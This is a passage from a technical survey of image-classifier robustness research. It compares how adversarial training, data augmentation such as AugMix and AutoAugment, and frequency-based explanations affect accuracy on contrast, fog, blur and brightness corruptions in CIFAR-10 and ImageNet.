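Kireev and colleagues repeated the experiment on ImageNet-100, which keeps every tenth ImageNet class and uses pictures of 224 by 224 pixels. Adversarial training raised average accuracy on corrupted pictures only slightly, from 47.5% to 48.4% with the best L2 radius and to 47.7% with L∞ training. Clean accuracy fell slightly, from 86.6% to 86.3% and 86.5%, respectively.

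The 0.9-point gain came from severities 3 to 5, where the L2-trained network was up to 2.5 points more accurate than the standard one. It was slightly less accurate at severities 1 and 2. Some of the gain may also reflect robustness to JPEG compression rather than to the named corruptions, because the test used the released ImageNet-C files, which are JPEG-compressed. On CIFAR-10-C, adversarial training at radius 0.1 raised accuracy on JPEG-compressed images from 79.3% to 90.2%.

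The ImageNet-100 results are averages over all 15 corruptions, so they don't settle whether a small radius harms contrast on larger pictures too.

### Calibration on corrupted pictures

A classifier is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right about 70% of the time when its confidence is 70%. To measure this, Kireev and colleagues sort predictions into 15 bins by confidence and compute the expected calibration error:

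ECE = Σ over bins of (share of predictions in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|

On CIFAR-10-C, the standard model's error was 16.6% and the L2-trained model's was 10.5%. On clean images, adversarial training made calibration slightly worse, raising calibration error from 2.9% to 3.7%.

Smaller logits could explain part of the improvement, since all the CIFAR-10 networks were overconfident. Dividing each network's logits by its own temperature, fitted on clean pictures, reduced the calibration error on corrupted pictures to 11.3% for the standard model and 5.8% for the L2-trained one. The adversarially trained network's confidence therefore follows its accuracy better on corrupted pictures, and not only because its logits are smaller overall.

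The ImageNet-100 results give less support to the claim that adversarial training improves calibration. L2 training lowered calibration error on corrupted pictures from 10.0% to 9.4%, but after temperature scaling the standard network (6.4%) and the L2-trained one (6.5%) were practically equal. L∞ training made calibration worse, with an error of 12.4% before scaling. Low calibration error also doesn't prove that a classifier is useful, because, as Kireev and colleagues point out, one that gives every class the same probability is perfectly calibrated.

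### Other ways to reduce sensitivity to small changes

If classifiers do worse on low-contrast images specifically because they were trained on adversarial perturbations, other training methods should avoid the problem. Kireev and colleagues compared several methods using the same ResNet-18, tuning each method's main setting.

Gradient regularisation adds a penalty on the size of the loss gradient g. It is closely related to adversarial training, because for a small enough radius the loss is nearly a straight-line function of the pixels:

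max over ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε of L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + ε·‖g‖₂

Noise training adds Gaussian noise to the training pictures. AdvProp, a method from Xie and colleagues, trains on both clean and L∞-attacked pictures but gives each kind its own batch normalisation layers. At test time, the network uses only the batch normalisation layers for clean pictures.

| Accuracy (%) | Clean | Brightness | Contrast | Fog | Defocus blur | All 15 |
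|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.1 | 93.3 | 76.4 | 88.5 | 83.8 | 74.6 |
| Gradient regularisation | 93.4 | 91.9 | 68.1 | 83.1 | 83.9 | 78.3 |
| Noise in every picture | 92.5 | 91.0 | 58.4 | 71.5 | 78.8 | 80.5 |
| Noise in half the pictures | 93.2 | 91.2 | 66.3 | 78.7 | 86.5 | 85.0 |
| AdvProp | 94.7 | 92.8 | 68.6 | 88.2 | 87.1 | 82.9 |
| L2 adversarial training | 93.6 | 92.0 | 63.5 | 77.5 | 87.1 | 83.4 |

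All five alternatives to standard training lower accuracy on contrast by at least 7 points, including the two that involve no attack and the one that only penalises gradients. So the drop seems to come from making a network less sensitive to small pixel changes in general.

AdvProp keeps almost all of the standard model's accuracy on fog and matches adversarial training on defocus blur. The fog result may be due to the separate normalisation layers, the clean pictures in training, or the switch from L2 to L∞ perturbations. Mixing clean pictures into ordinary L∞ training didn't raise average accuracy, but those results aren't split by corruption.

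When every training picture contains noise of standard deviation 0.05, the network's loss is lowest at about that noise level and higher on cleaner pictures, which Kireev and colleagues call overfitting to the size of the noise. Leaving half the pictures clean largely fixes this, even with stronger noise, and turns a 5-point drop on defocus blur into a gain of almost 3 points. Adversarial training didn't overfit to its radius in this way.

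Changing how the attacker's limit is measured didn't help with contrast either. Kireev and colleagues also developed a version of adversarial training that perturbs the network's internal features as well as the pixels. This approximates a limit on how different a picture looks, but takes less computation. It raised the average to 84.1% but scored 62.6% on contrast, slightly below ordinary L2 training.

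### Contrast robustness without adversarial training

AutoAugment trains a network on images altered by a learned mixture of operations, chosen to raise clean accuracy. Yin and colleagues removed its brightness and contrast operations, because the benchmark tests those, and trained a Wide-ResNet on CIFAR-10 with the rest. The network was 95.3% accurate on the contrast corruption, less than 2 points below its clean accuracy of 96.9%. Their standard model was 82.3% accurate on the same corruption, and their adversarially trained model was 77.0% accurate. The AutoAugment network was also more accurate than both on brightness (96.4%), fog (94.6%) and defocus blur (92.3%).

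Training with AutoAugment raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet images corrupted in memory, from 44.5% to 56.6% for contrast changes and from 69.8% to 74.1% for brightness changes. Accuracy on uncorrupted images rose by only 1 percentage point.

A network can therefore become much less sensitive to contrast without any training against attacks. Yin and colleagues don't report this network's accuracy under attack, but it very probably doesn't resist attacks. Its accuracy fell by 18.6 points on shot noise, compared with 4.5 points for the adversarially trained network. When moderate random noise often makes a network misclassify a picture, the isoperimetric inequality implies that errors lie very close to many of the noisy copies. Running a standard attack on the network would take little compute and show whether this inference is correct.

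The contrast corruption may also not have been entirely new to this network, because AutoAugment's operations include equalisation, which changes contrast by spreading pixel values evenly over the available range. *AugMix* (Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues, 2019) removed more of the overlap between training and test alterations, taking out colour, sharpness and Cutout (which blanks out part of the picture) as well as brightness and contrast. In its tests, AutoAugment raised average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C by only 3 points, compared with almost 9 in Yin and colleagues' tests. The networks and corruptions also differed somewhat, but the gap suggests that similarity between training and test alterations accounts for part of AutoAugment's success.

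AugMix, the method that Hendrycks and colleagues propose, applies the same reduced set of operations differently. It puts each picture x through three random chains of one to three operations, such as rotation, and blends the results with the original:

x' = m·x + (1 − m)·(w₁·chain₁(x) + w₂·chain₂(x) + w₃·chain₃(x))

The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ are random and add up to 1, and m is a random number between 0 and 1. The training loss includes a term that is zero only when the network gives the same probabilities for the original and two such blends. This term directly penalizes changes in the predicted probabilities, but it doesn't penalize shifts that add the same amount to every logit.

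Across four architectures, average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C was 87.5% for networks trained with AugMix, 71.0% for standard networks and 72.8% for adversarially trained ones. Hendrycks and colleagues report that AugMix improved accuracy on every corruption, including contrast and brightness, at every severity.

Adding adversarial training to AugMix helps a little more. Kireev and colleagues measured these averages on CIFAR-10-C with their ResNet-18:

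| Accuracy on corrupted pictures (%) | Alone | With L∞ adversarial training | With L2 adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard augmentation | 74.6 | 82.7 | 83.4 |
| AugMix without the stability term | 86.6 | 87.8 | 88.3 |
| AugMix with the stability term | 88.6 | 89.0 | 89.0 |

L2 adversarial training adds 8.8 points to a standard network but only 0.4 to full AugMix. The two methods thus seem to fix many of the same errors, though there is also less room for improvement above 88%. Only averages are available for the combined networks, so it is not known whether they keep AugMix's gains on contrast. Kireev and colleagues did not attack their AugMix, AdvProp or noise-trained networks, so it is unclear how much resistance to attacks comes with those networks' gains.

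### Training on one corruption and testing on another

Training directly on blurred or noisy pictures also tests whether robustness spreads to changes not used in training. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) started with an ImageNet classifier that was a vision transformer, a network that processes a picture as a sequence of patches. They trained it further on 10,000 pictures with either Gaussian blur or Gaussian noise, making a separate network for each of three strengths. Despite the title, this is not adversarial training in the usual sense, because the method does not search for the most harmful perturbation.

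Accuracy on new blurred pictures rose from 64.9% for the original network to 72.5%, 74.4% and 75.3% for the networks trained on increasingly strong blur. With 1,000 test pictures, the difference between the last two is within sampling error. Training on noise similarly improved accuracy on noisy pictures. But training on either distortion barely changed accuracy on the other or on clean pictures.

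This training seems to have changed little inside the networks. Gao and colleagues broke a late layer's activity into many sparse features and compared each clean picture's features with those of its corrupted copy. The distribution of similarities was nearly the same before and after training on blur. However, the trained networks reached the correct class in earlier layers.

These results conflict with the CIFAR-10 experiments, where training a ResNet-18 with noise in half the images raised accuracy on glass blur from 56.6% to 79.3%. That network was trained on noisy images from the start, whereas Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a trained network for at most ten passes through a small dataset. Brief fine-tuning may improve accuracy on one corruption without changing the features that determine how the network responds to others.

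Training on a variety of corruptions seems to help more. Yin and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks on all the corruptions but one and tested them on the one left out. Compared with the standard model, accuracy rose from 82.3% to 90.2% on contrast and from 84.6% to 95.0% on defocus blur, but fell slightly on brightness, from 94.9% to 94.1%. The corruptions aren't independent, though, since the network tested on contrast had trained on fog, which also lowers contrast, and the one tested on defocus blur had trained on other blurs.

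### When robustness appears during training

Ordinary training may remove some robustness. In *Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) compared a network's internal features for clean and corrupted pictures at different stages of standard training. In the first layers, the features were most similar early in training, then grew steadily less similar. In the deeper layers, similarity did not decline steadily.

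Two remedies raised the accuracy of an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C. Freezing the first layers early in training raised it from 39.2% to 42.5%. Returning those layers to an earlier state midway through training, and changing them only slowly afterward, raised it to 43.1%. Accuracy on clean images sometimes fell. It dropped from 76.6% to 74.5% when freezing was combined with label smoothing, a common training technique.

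One of their own checks casts doubt on the explanation. On a smaller network, they varied when they froze the first layers, from the start of training to epoch 40, and robustness declined slightly the later they did it. Layers frozen at the start keep their random initial weights, so they can't have learned anything robust. The benefit may come less from preserving good early features than from preventing the first layers from adapting closely to clean pictures.

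Yang and colleagues give ImageNet-C results only as totals, so brightness, contrast and blur could have contributed very different amounts. They cite earlier work in which resistance to attacks also peaked early in adversarial training and then declined. Whether the two declines have a common cause is unknown.

### How the training pictures affect resistance to attacks

Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019), in *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, studied how photometric transformations of the data change a network's robustness to attacks. The experiments described so far studied the reverse, how training against attacks changes the response to such transformations. Ding, Lui and colleagues altered all the pictures in a dataset, trained a new network on the altered version, and attacked it on test pictures altered in the same way, so every network was tested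 on the kind of picture it was trained on.

For CIFAR-10 they used a saturation operation that pushes pixel values towards 0 and 1:

x' = sign(2x − 1) · |2x − 1|^(2/p) / 2 + 1/2

Setting the level p to 2 leaves the picture unchanged. Higher levels push pixel values towards 0 or 1, and lower levels pull them towards mid-grey. At p = 16, two neighbouring pixels with values of 0.4 and 0.6 become 0.09 and 0.91, so the difference between them grows fourfold, while the attacker's limit stays at 8/255.

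At that level, adversarially trained networks classified 79.7% of attacked pictures correctly, compared with 43.2% for the original dataset and 33.0% at p = 1. Standard networks had almost the same clean accuracy at every level from the original up to p = 16. Smoothing MNIST's digits lowered the accuracy of adversarially trained networks under attack, while standard networks remained as accurate as before.

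A reversible change to the pixels can't make the classes harder to tell apart in principle, because a classifier could undo the change first. But it can move pictures of different classes closer together, which makes an attack of fixed size more powerful, or farther apart, which makes it less powerful.

Distance between classes doesn't fully explain the differences in robustness, however. Ding and colleagues lowered the contrast of a black-and-white version of MNIST until its classes were exactly as far apart as those of a smoothed version. Attacks left 98.5% of the predictions unchanged on the low-contrast digits but only 89.6% on the smoothed ones. The differences also remained when attacks could push pixel values below 0 or above 1, which ruled out the explanation that saturated pictures leave the attacker less room within those limits.

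Ding and colleagues brightened or darkened all of CIFAR-10 by raising each pixel value to a power between 0.6 and 1.4. Standard networks were about equally accurate on every version, but the accuracy of adversarially trained networks under attack varied widely. The same training method could therefore look much more or less effective on a dataset photographed in different light.

Pan and Zufelt (2020), in *On Intrinsic Dataset Properties for Adversarial Machine Learning*, found a similar pattern without adversarial training. They trained separate networks on pictures at half, normal and double contrast. On MNIST, all three had clean accuracies of about 98%, but under attacks of 2/255 the half-contrast network was 7 to 8 points less accurate than the others. Under one attack of 16/255, the gap reached 33 points. In several CIFAR-10 tests at 16/255, however, the double-contrast network did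 worse than the normal-contrast one.

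## Tests of the frequency explanation

Adversarial training tends to make classifiers more robust to noise and many kinds of blur, but less robust to fog and contrast changes. Yin and colleagues hypothesize that both effects occur because adversarial training makes a network rely on low spatial frequencies, such as shading and large shapes, and ignore high ones, such as fine texture. The network would then lose little accuracy when blur or noise spoils fine detail, but a lot when something disturbs the low frequencies. They apply the same explanation to training with random noise, which has similar side effects.

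### Pictures as sums of waves

The Fourier transform rewrites a picture as a sum of striped wave patterns. For one colour channel of N by N pixels:

F(u, v) = Σ x(a, b) · exp(−2πi(ua + vb)/N)

The sum runs over all pixel positions (a, b), i is the square root of −1, and u and v count the waves across and down the picture. The size of F(u, v) is the strength of that wave, and its angle as a complex number gives the position of the stripes. The zero frequency, F(0, 0), has no stripes and is the sum of all the pixel values.

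Photometric transformations change wave strengths in quite different ways. The table shows this for a row of four pixels with values 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The blur gives each pixel a weight of 1/2 and each of its neighbours 1/4, treating the two ends of the row as neighbours.

| | Zero frequency | One wave | Two waves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.00 | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| Brightness, 0.1 added | 2.40 | 0.57 | 0.40 |
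| Contrast, c = 0.5 | 2.00 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Blur | 2.00 | 0.28 | 0.00 |

Adding brightness changes only the zero frequency, which is the image's average value. Lowering contrast weakens all the other frequencies by the same factor, while blur weakens high frequencies most. Sharpening strengthens high frequencies most. Sharpening with Kornia's smoothing weights and a sharpness factor of 2 makes stripes that alternate from one pixel to the next almost twice as strong.

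To decide whether a corruption C is high-frequency or low-frequency, Yin and colleagues look at the difference between the corrupted picture and the original. They filter out the slow waves with a high-pass filter H and compute the share of the difference that survives:

high-frequency share = ‖H(C(x) − x)‖² / ‖C(x) − x‖²

High frequencies make up a large share of the change that noise and many blurs make to an image, but a small share of the change from contrast and fog. On CIFAR-10-C, the adversarially trained model's accuracy relative to the standard model's was generally higher on corruptions with a larger high-frequency share.

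### Fourier heat maps and band-limited noise

A correlation across 15 corruptions is weak evidence, since the corruptions differ in much besides frequency. Yin and colleagues therefore disturbed one frequency at a time and drew the results as a Fourier heat map:

1. Take a single wave pattern and scale it to an L2 norm of 1.
2. Multiply it by a chosen size and a random sign, and add it to a test picture, treating each colour channel independently.
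3. Do this for many pictures and record the network's error rate.
4. Repeat for every wave, and plot the error rates on a grid with the lowest frequencies in the centre.

The CIFAR-10 test added waves with a norm of 4 to 1,000 test pictures. If the norm applies to each channel, each wave raises and lowers pixel values by up to about 0.18. The standard model made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. The adversarially trained model and a noise-trained one did far better than the standard model at high frequencies and somewhat worse at the very lowest.

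The ImageNet heat maps, which use a norm of 15.7, show the same trade-off for noise training. They don't include an adversarially trained network, so they provide no direct evidence about adversarial training on larger images.

A second test on CIFAR-10 used random noise restricted to a band of frequencies, with a fixed norm of 8. In the lowest band, a square of 3 by 3 frequencies, the standard model made less than half as many errors as either the adversarially trained or the noise-trained model. With high-frequency noise, both were far more accurate than the standard model.

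These two tests are good evidence that the released robust CIFAR-10 model is unusually sensitive to low-frequency patterns added to an image. They do not establish that this sensitivity explains the model's trouble with contrast and fog.

Yin and colleagues also drew heat maps of how far the logits move, but they used raw L2 distances, which don't allow a fair comparison between a robust model and a standard one.

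### Filters placed before the network

If relying on low frequencies causes the trade-off, forcing a network to rely on them should reproduce it. Yin and colleagues trained networks behind a filter that removes some frequencies from every picture. The low-pass filter keeps patterns of up to 7 waves across a CIFAR-10 picture or 22 across an ImageNet one. Accuracy in percent, averaged over the five severities, was as follows:

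| | CIFAR-10, no filter | CIFAR-10, low-pass | CIFAR-10, high-pass | ImageNet, no filter | ImageNet, low-pass | ImageNet, high-pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 96.3 | 92.4 | 93.8 | 76.2 | 70.8 | 75.0 |
| Brightness | 94.9 | 90.0 | 92.8 | 69.8 | 62.1 | 69.2 |
| Contrast | 82.3 | 69.2 | 78.1 | 44.5 | 34.7 | 49.1 |
| Fog | 90.0 | 81.9 | 88.1 | 57.2 | 40.3 | 64.6 |
| Defocus blur | 84.6 | 90.6 | 74.9 | 50.2 | 58.0 | 44.1 |

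The low-pass filter reproduces the pattern on both datasets, and lower clean accuracy doesn't explain it. On CIFAR-10, the accuracy drop on contrast grew from 14.0 to 23.2 points with the filter, while the drop on defocus blur shrank from 11.7 to 1.7. None of the filtered networks had adversarial training, so the test shows the effect of forcing a network to rely on low frequencies, but it doesn't show that adversarial training works the same way.

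The high-pass results are less consistent. On ImageNet, the filter raised accuracy on contrast and fog, as the hypothesis predicts, but on CIFAR-10 it lowered accuracy on contrast by about 4 points, more than it lowered clean accuracy.

The high-pass filter removes less than 1% of the frequencies in an ImageNet picture. As the paper defines it, the filter deletes only the zero frequency and the waves that run exactly across or down the picture. Deleting the zero frequency gives each colour channel an average of zero, so the benchmark's contrast change then multiplies the whole input by c. A ReLU network without biases would predict the same class at any contrast. The gain on ImageNet may therefore come from removing the average rather than from greater use of fine detail, although CIFAR-10 should then have shown a gain too, and it did not.

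### Fog noise, brightness and contrast

One of Yin and colleagues' own experiments counts against the simple version of the hypothesis. They measured how strongly fog changes each frequency on average, generated random noise with the same strengths, and trained a network on pictures with this "fog noise" added. The network did become more robust to low-frequency waves, but it became worse at fog:

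| Fog severity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 96.1 | 94.8 | 94.0 | 90.7 | 74.3 |
| Training with fog noise | 90.9 | 87.3 | 81.2 | 71.8 | 46.3 |

Robustness to low-frequency noise is therefore not enough for robustness to a low-frequency corruption such as fog. The paper attributes this to natural pictures holding most of their content at low frequencies, so a network can learn to ignore fine detail but still needs slow variation to classify them. Another likely reason is that added noise imitates fog's texture but doesn't weaken the original picture as fog does.

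Brightness is harder to reconcile with the hypothesis, at least on CIFAR-10. The benchmark's brightness change acts mostly on the zero frequency, the lowest, yet it reduces the robust model's accuracy even less than the standard model's. The plot of accuracy against high-frequency share doesn't show this because it doesn't adjust for the robust model's lower clean accuracy.

The heat maps conflict with this result less than they seem to, because a network could tolerate uniform brightening and still fail on the colour tints and shading that the maps also cover. If each channel gets its own random sign, the perturbation at the centre of the map raises or lowers all three channels together only a quarter of the time, and otherwise it tints the picture. The waves next to the centre add shading from one side of the picture to the other.

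Changing contrast adds or subtracts a scaled copy of the picture's own pattern, so it counts as a low-frequency corruption only because natural pictures are mostly low-frequency. Every wave keeps its position and its strength relative to the others. Noise adds a pattern unrelated to the picture, so an error rate under noise doesn't predict an error rate under lower contrast. The rival explanation, that the network ignores the remaining pattern because it is too faint, doesn't depend on frequency.

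Lowering a picture's contrast before or after filtering gives the same result, so the network behind the low-pass filter receives the kind of picture it was trained on, only fainter. It still loses more accuracy than the unfiltered network, which suggests that fine detail helps a network recognise faint pictures. A weaker version of the hypothesis could therefore be right about contrast. Robust models may lose accuracy at low contrast because they use less fine detail, and not because low contrast mainly disturbs slow variation.

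The frequency explanation also fits poorly with results on sharpness. Sharpening acts most strongly on the highest spatial frequencies, so a network that ignored them would hardly respond to it. Yet Teterwak and colleagues found that their robust model's logits responded much more strongly to sharpness than the standard model's did. The robust model must have been sensitive to fine detail, even if its predictions depended on it less.

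### Different results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Later studies found that the shift towards low frequencies depends on the dataset. *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* (Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2021) restricted attacks to one frequency at a time. On CIFAR-10, the standard network was most vulnerable to high-frequency attacks and the adversarially trained one to low-frequency attacks, which agrees with the heat maps. This reversal did not appear on ImageNet or the smaller TinyImageNet, where standard networks were already most sensitive at low and middle frequencies and adversarial training made them more resistant across the whole range.

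If a shift towards low frequencies caused the loss of accuracy when contrast changes, robust ImageNet networks should lose less accuracy than robust CIFAR-10 networks. They lose more, even at the same contrast factor. This is evidence against the frequency explanation, but it isn't conclusive. Maiya and colleagues measured worst-case perturbations, not photometric changes, and adversarial training did concentrate the important frequencies further on ImageNet.

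Maiya and colleagues also trained networks against attacks limited to low frequencies, and those networks resisted low-frequency attacks well. They present this as contradicting the fog-noise result, but the two results are compatible, because the fog-noise network also became more robust to low-frequency waves, even though it failed on fog.

*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) also supports the dependence on the dataset. It compares the frequencies of attacks on vision transformers. Attacks on a standard ImageNet model contained less fine detail than attacks on a standard CIFAR-10 model, but more middle-frequency content than attacks on an adversarially trained ImageNet model.

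Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, avoid attacks and use the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. They prove that the Fourier transform of this gradient is the gradient with respect to the waves, so it gives the sensitivity to each frequency directly. With G as the transformed gradient, the share of sensitivity at distance k from the zero frequency is:

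Pₖ = Σ |G(u, v)|² at distance k / Σ |G(u, v)|² at all distances of 1 or more

Standard ImageNet networks were sensitive to a wide range of frequencies, and the profile varied with the dataset, training method and architecture. The measure leaves out the zero frequency, so it can't detect sensitivity to uniform brightening. It also gives only each frequency's share of the total sensitivity, so a network can have a large share at low frequencies because its sensitivity to high ones has fallen.

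### Shape, texture and black-and-white pictures

A related idea is that robust models recognise objects by shape, which survives the loss of fine detail, while standard models use texture. Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs*, tested this with pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, adversarially trained networks chose the shape about 67% of the time and standard networks about 25%.

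They also tested the networks on ImageNet-C. For each pair of standard and robust networks, they used only pictures whose originals both networks classified correctly, so lower clean accuracy can't explain the differences. The table gives the results for ResNet-50 in percent and includes two networks trained with AdvProp, which uses both clean and attacked pictures. The AdvProp networks may score slightly below 100% on the originals, because their results weren't used to select the pictures.

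| | Standard | AdvProp, radius 1 | AdvProp, radius 5 | Adversarially trained, radius 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses shape | 22.2 | 31.8 | 36.9 | 70.4 |
| Brightness | 85.7 | 86.8 | 88.3 | 79.4 |
| Contrast | 53.7 | 56.6 | 61.6 | 3.5 |
| Fog | 56.8 | 54.8 | 58.6 | 3.8 |
| Defocus blur | 43.8 | 49.7 | 56.1 | 38.0 |
| Motion blur | 44.9 | 48.3 | 54.6 | 50.2 |
| Glass blur | 20.7 | 30.4 | 37.7 | 51.5 |

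A network's preference for shape doesn't predict its accuracy on low-contrast pictures. Both rise from the standard network to the second AdvProp network, but the fully adversarially trained network has the strongest preference for shape and classifies almost no low-contrast pictures correctly. It also does worse than the standard network on defocus blur, though better on motion and glass blur.

The brightness results here fit the frequency hypothesis better than those on CIFAR-10. The robust ResNet-50 loses 20.6 points and the standard one 14.3. The gap is much larger for GoogLeNet, an older architecture, with the robust network at 51.1% and the standard one at 91.6%. ImageNet-C brightens pictures more than CIFAR-10-C does, possibly beyond what robust networks can tolerate. Even so, brightening harms the robust ResNet-50 far less than low contrast does, though both count as low-frequency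 changes.

Chen and colleagues also converted the same pictures to pure black and white, which is roughly what an extreme increase in contrast does to a grey picture once pixel values clip. The robust ResNet-50, which fails almost completely on faint pictures, classified 53.9% of these correctly, compared with 17.0% for the standard one. This fits the faintness account, but the frequency account can also explain it, because the conversion removes fine texture.

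Blurring images tests more directly whether texture matters. In *What Do Adversarially Robust Models Look At?*, Itazuri, Fukuhara and colleagues (2019) blurred ImageNet pictures with increasingly wide Gaussian kernels, up to 7 pixels across. The adversarially trained networks lost about as much accuracy as the standard ones. But under repeated median filtering, which replaces each pixel with the median of its surroundings, the adversarially trained networks became more accurate than the standard ones.

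Median filtering and Gaussian blur both remove fine texture, but a median filter keeps strong edges crisp while Gaussian blur softens all edges. Itazuri and colleagues conclude that robust networks depend on strong edges. Because a strong edge contains both high and low frequencies, this would explain why ImageNet results on blur are so mixed, and it would mean that describing these networks as relying on low frequencies is too simple.

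The same study reversed pixel values around a fixed mean for each colour, which is equivalent to a contrast factor of −1. This leaves the strength of every frequency except zero unchanged. The standard ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 75.8% to 32.4%, and the adversarially trained one's fell from 71.5% to 23.3%, a drop almost 5 percentage points larger. Explanations based on frequency or faintness don't predict this. The networks may have learned which parts of objects are usually light or dark.

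### Filters inside robust networks

The weights provide another test of the hypothesis. A convolutional filter with similar neighbouring weights averages over pixels, so it passes slow variation across the image and suppresses fast variation. Chen and colleagues measured total variation, the summed differences between neighbouring weights. Adversarial training lowered its average from 110.2 to 63.6 in AlexNet and from 36.5 to 22.8 in GoogLeNet. In ResNet-50 the average rose slightly, from 18.4 to 20.0, although the first layer's filters became smoother.

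Adding noise to pictures hardly changed the smoothness of the robust AlexNet's first-layer outputs, whereas the standard AlexNet let the noise through. Filters like the robust network's should also reduce the effect of mild blur, because blur mainly removes what they already suppress. However, total variation is an imperfect measure of smoothness because it also falls when all the weights shrink. Itazuri and colleagues found smaller first-layer weights in their robust networks and linked them to insensitivity to weak edges, which would also matter for contrast.

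Huang, Tao and colleagues (2022), in *What Do Adversarially trained Neural Networks Focus*, tested how much a robust CIFAR-10 network depends on fine detail. They kept only the lowest 16 by 16 frequencies of each 32 by 32 image. Accuracy fell from 76.7% to 74.2%, and accuracy under attack rose from 43.1% to 46.1%. This filter acts as a strong blur, so the result agrees with the small drops in accuracy that robust CIFAR-10 models show on the blur corruptions.

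Huang and colleagues also measured the ratio of low-frequency to high-frequency content in the first layer's output. It reached 6.36 in the adversarially trained network and 2.03 in the standard one. They counted only the average of each output channel as low frequency and everything else as high, so the higher ratio means that the adversarially trained network's first-layer outputs vary less around their averages. Lowering the contrast would weaken that variation further, though they didn't test this.

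*Adversarial Robustness through the Lens of Convolutional Filters* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2022), a larger survey, points to a different mechanism. It compared 71 publicly available robust models with standard models of the same architectures. In the first layer of the robust models, many 3-by-3 filters did little more than add up the colour channels at a single pixel. Such a filter treats all frequencies alike. Gavrikov and Keuper suggest that these filters and the ReLU that follows act together as a threshold that removes small perturbations from parts of the picture.

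In the deepest layers, the standard models' filters resembled Gaussian blur, while the robust models' filters were more varied, so smooth filters are not a general mark of robust networks. Thresholds fit the faintness account of contrast better, since a weak pattern may never cross them. They don't obviously explain the tolerance of brightening, because adding a constant to every pixel can also push values across a threshold. This depends on whether the channel weights cancel for grey light, which nobody has reported for the surveyed models.

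### Low-pass filters in robust CLIP encoders

Adversarially fine-tuned CLIP encoders do have low-pass filters in their first layer, which turns small patches of the picture into lists of numbers. In *What Makes VLMs Robust?*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared the original CLIP with encoders trained by FARE and TeCoA. The FARE encoder's first-layer filters had become stronger at low frequencies and mostly weaker or unchanged at high ones.

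Nie and colleagues tested whether this matters by moving parts of the FARE encoder into the original CLIP one after another. On a dataset of everyday objects, the original CLIP classified no attacked pictures correctly. Replacing only its first layer raised accuracy on these pictures to 55.0%, and also replacing the attention part of the next block raised it to 80.7%. This experiment provides stronger evidence than a comparison of filters because it measures the effect of changing one part of a network.

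An encoder whose first layer already suppresses fine detail should respond less to blur, which removes that detail. The effect of brightness is less certain, because stronger low-frequency filters could amplify a uniform change but later layers might cancel it. The replaced attention part also responds very little to its input. Its output for a plain white picture had an average cosine similarity of 0.95 with its output for 500 random pictures, compared with 0.37 in the original CLIP. Nie and colleagues attribute this to attention that focuses on white, featureless regions, where small perturbations matter least. Brightening a picture enlarges such regions, but Nie and colleagues report no tests of brightness, contrast or blur.

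### Low-frequency reliance without adversarial training

A network can also come to rely on low frequencies without becoming much more resistant to attacks. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, began with networks trained to match recordings of human brain activity. Across these networks and their controls, resistance to attacks correlated with reliance on the lowest frequencies (rank correlation 0.87) and more strongly with reliance on a middle band (0.98).

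Shao and colleagues then trained networks directly to have each preference. In 30% or 50% of the training pictures, they left the waves in one band unchanged and scrambled the positions of all the others, so that only the chosen band showed a recognisable object. Training for the middle band did not make the networks more resistant to attacks and sometimes made them less resistant. Training for low frequencies made them modestly more resistant, even though it shifted their reliance towards those frequencies much further than matching them to brain recordings had. They conclude that the shift in frequency is probably a by-product of whatever makes the brain-matched networks robust.

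The same may be true of adversarial training, although none of these networks were adversarially trained. The method would also test Yin and colleagues' hypothesis more cleanly than filters do, because the trained network receives unfiltered images. If the networks steered towards low frequencies lost accuracy under contrast changes and fog but kept it under blur, reliance on low frequencies would be enough to produce the trade-off. Shao and colleagues tested the networks against attacks and compared them with brain activity, but did not test them on photometric changes.

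## Worst-case settings and proved bounds

The corruption benchmarks alter every picture at the same five severities and average the results. Outside a benchmark, a picture can arrive at any setting, and an attacker can pick the setting that does most harm to that particular picture. Write T(x, γ) for picture x altered with setting γ, and Γ for the range of permitted settings. Worst-case accuracy counts a picture only if the network f labels it correctly throughout the range:

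worst-case accuracy = share of pictures with f(T(x, γ)) = y for every γ in Γ

Worst-case accuracy, the share of pictures a network labels correctly at every setting, can be well below its accuracy at any single setting. If a network mislabels 10% of pictures after darkening and a different 10% after brightening, its accuracy is 90% at both settings, but its worst-case accuracy is at most 80%.

### Why a search over settings can be nearly complete

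An L∞ limit of 8/255 lets an attacker change each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 picture by any whole number from −8 to 8. The number of possible pictures has almost 3,800 digits, so nobody can try them all. Pixel attacks follow the gradient instead and may miss the worst picture.

Adding a constant to every pixel involves only one parameter. A shift of up to 0.2 in either direction is up to 51 levels on the 0-to-255 scale, which makes 103 possible pictures, including the original. A researcher can run the network on all of them, and if the label never changes, this proves that no shift in that range changes the label for that picture. Two parameters with 100 values each need 10,000 runs, which is slow but feasible, while five such parameters need ten billion.

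In *Beyond Lp Norms*, Sehwag, Stokes and Zhang alter each picture at 50 random settings, instead of searching a full grid, and keep the most harmful version. If 5% of the range fools the network, all 50 draws miss that part about 8% of the time. Gradient search worked poorly for them because the loss often rises and falls several times as a single setting changes, so a search that only climbs can stop at a peak that isn't the highest.

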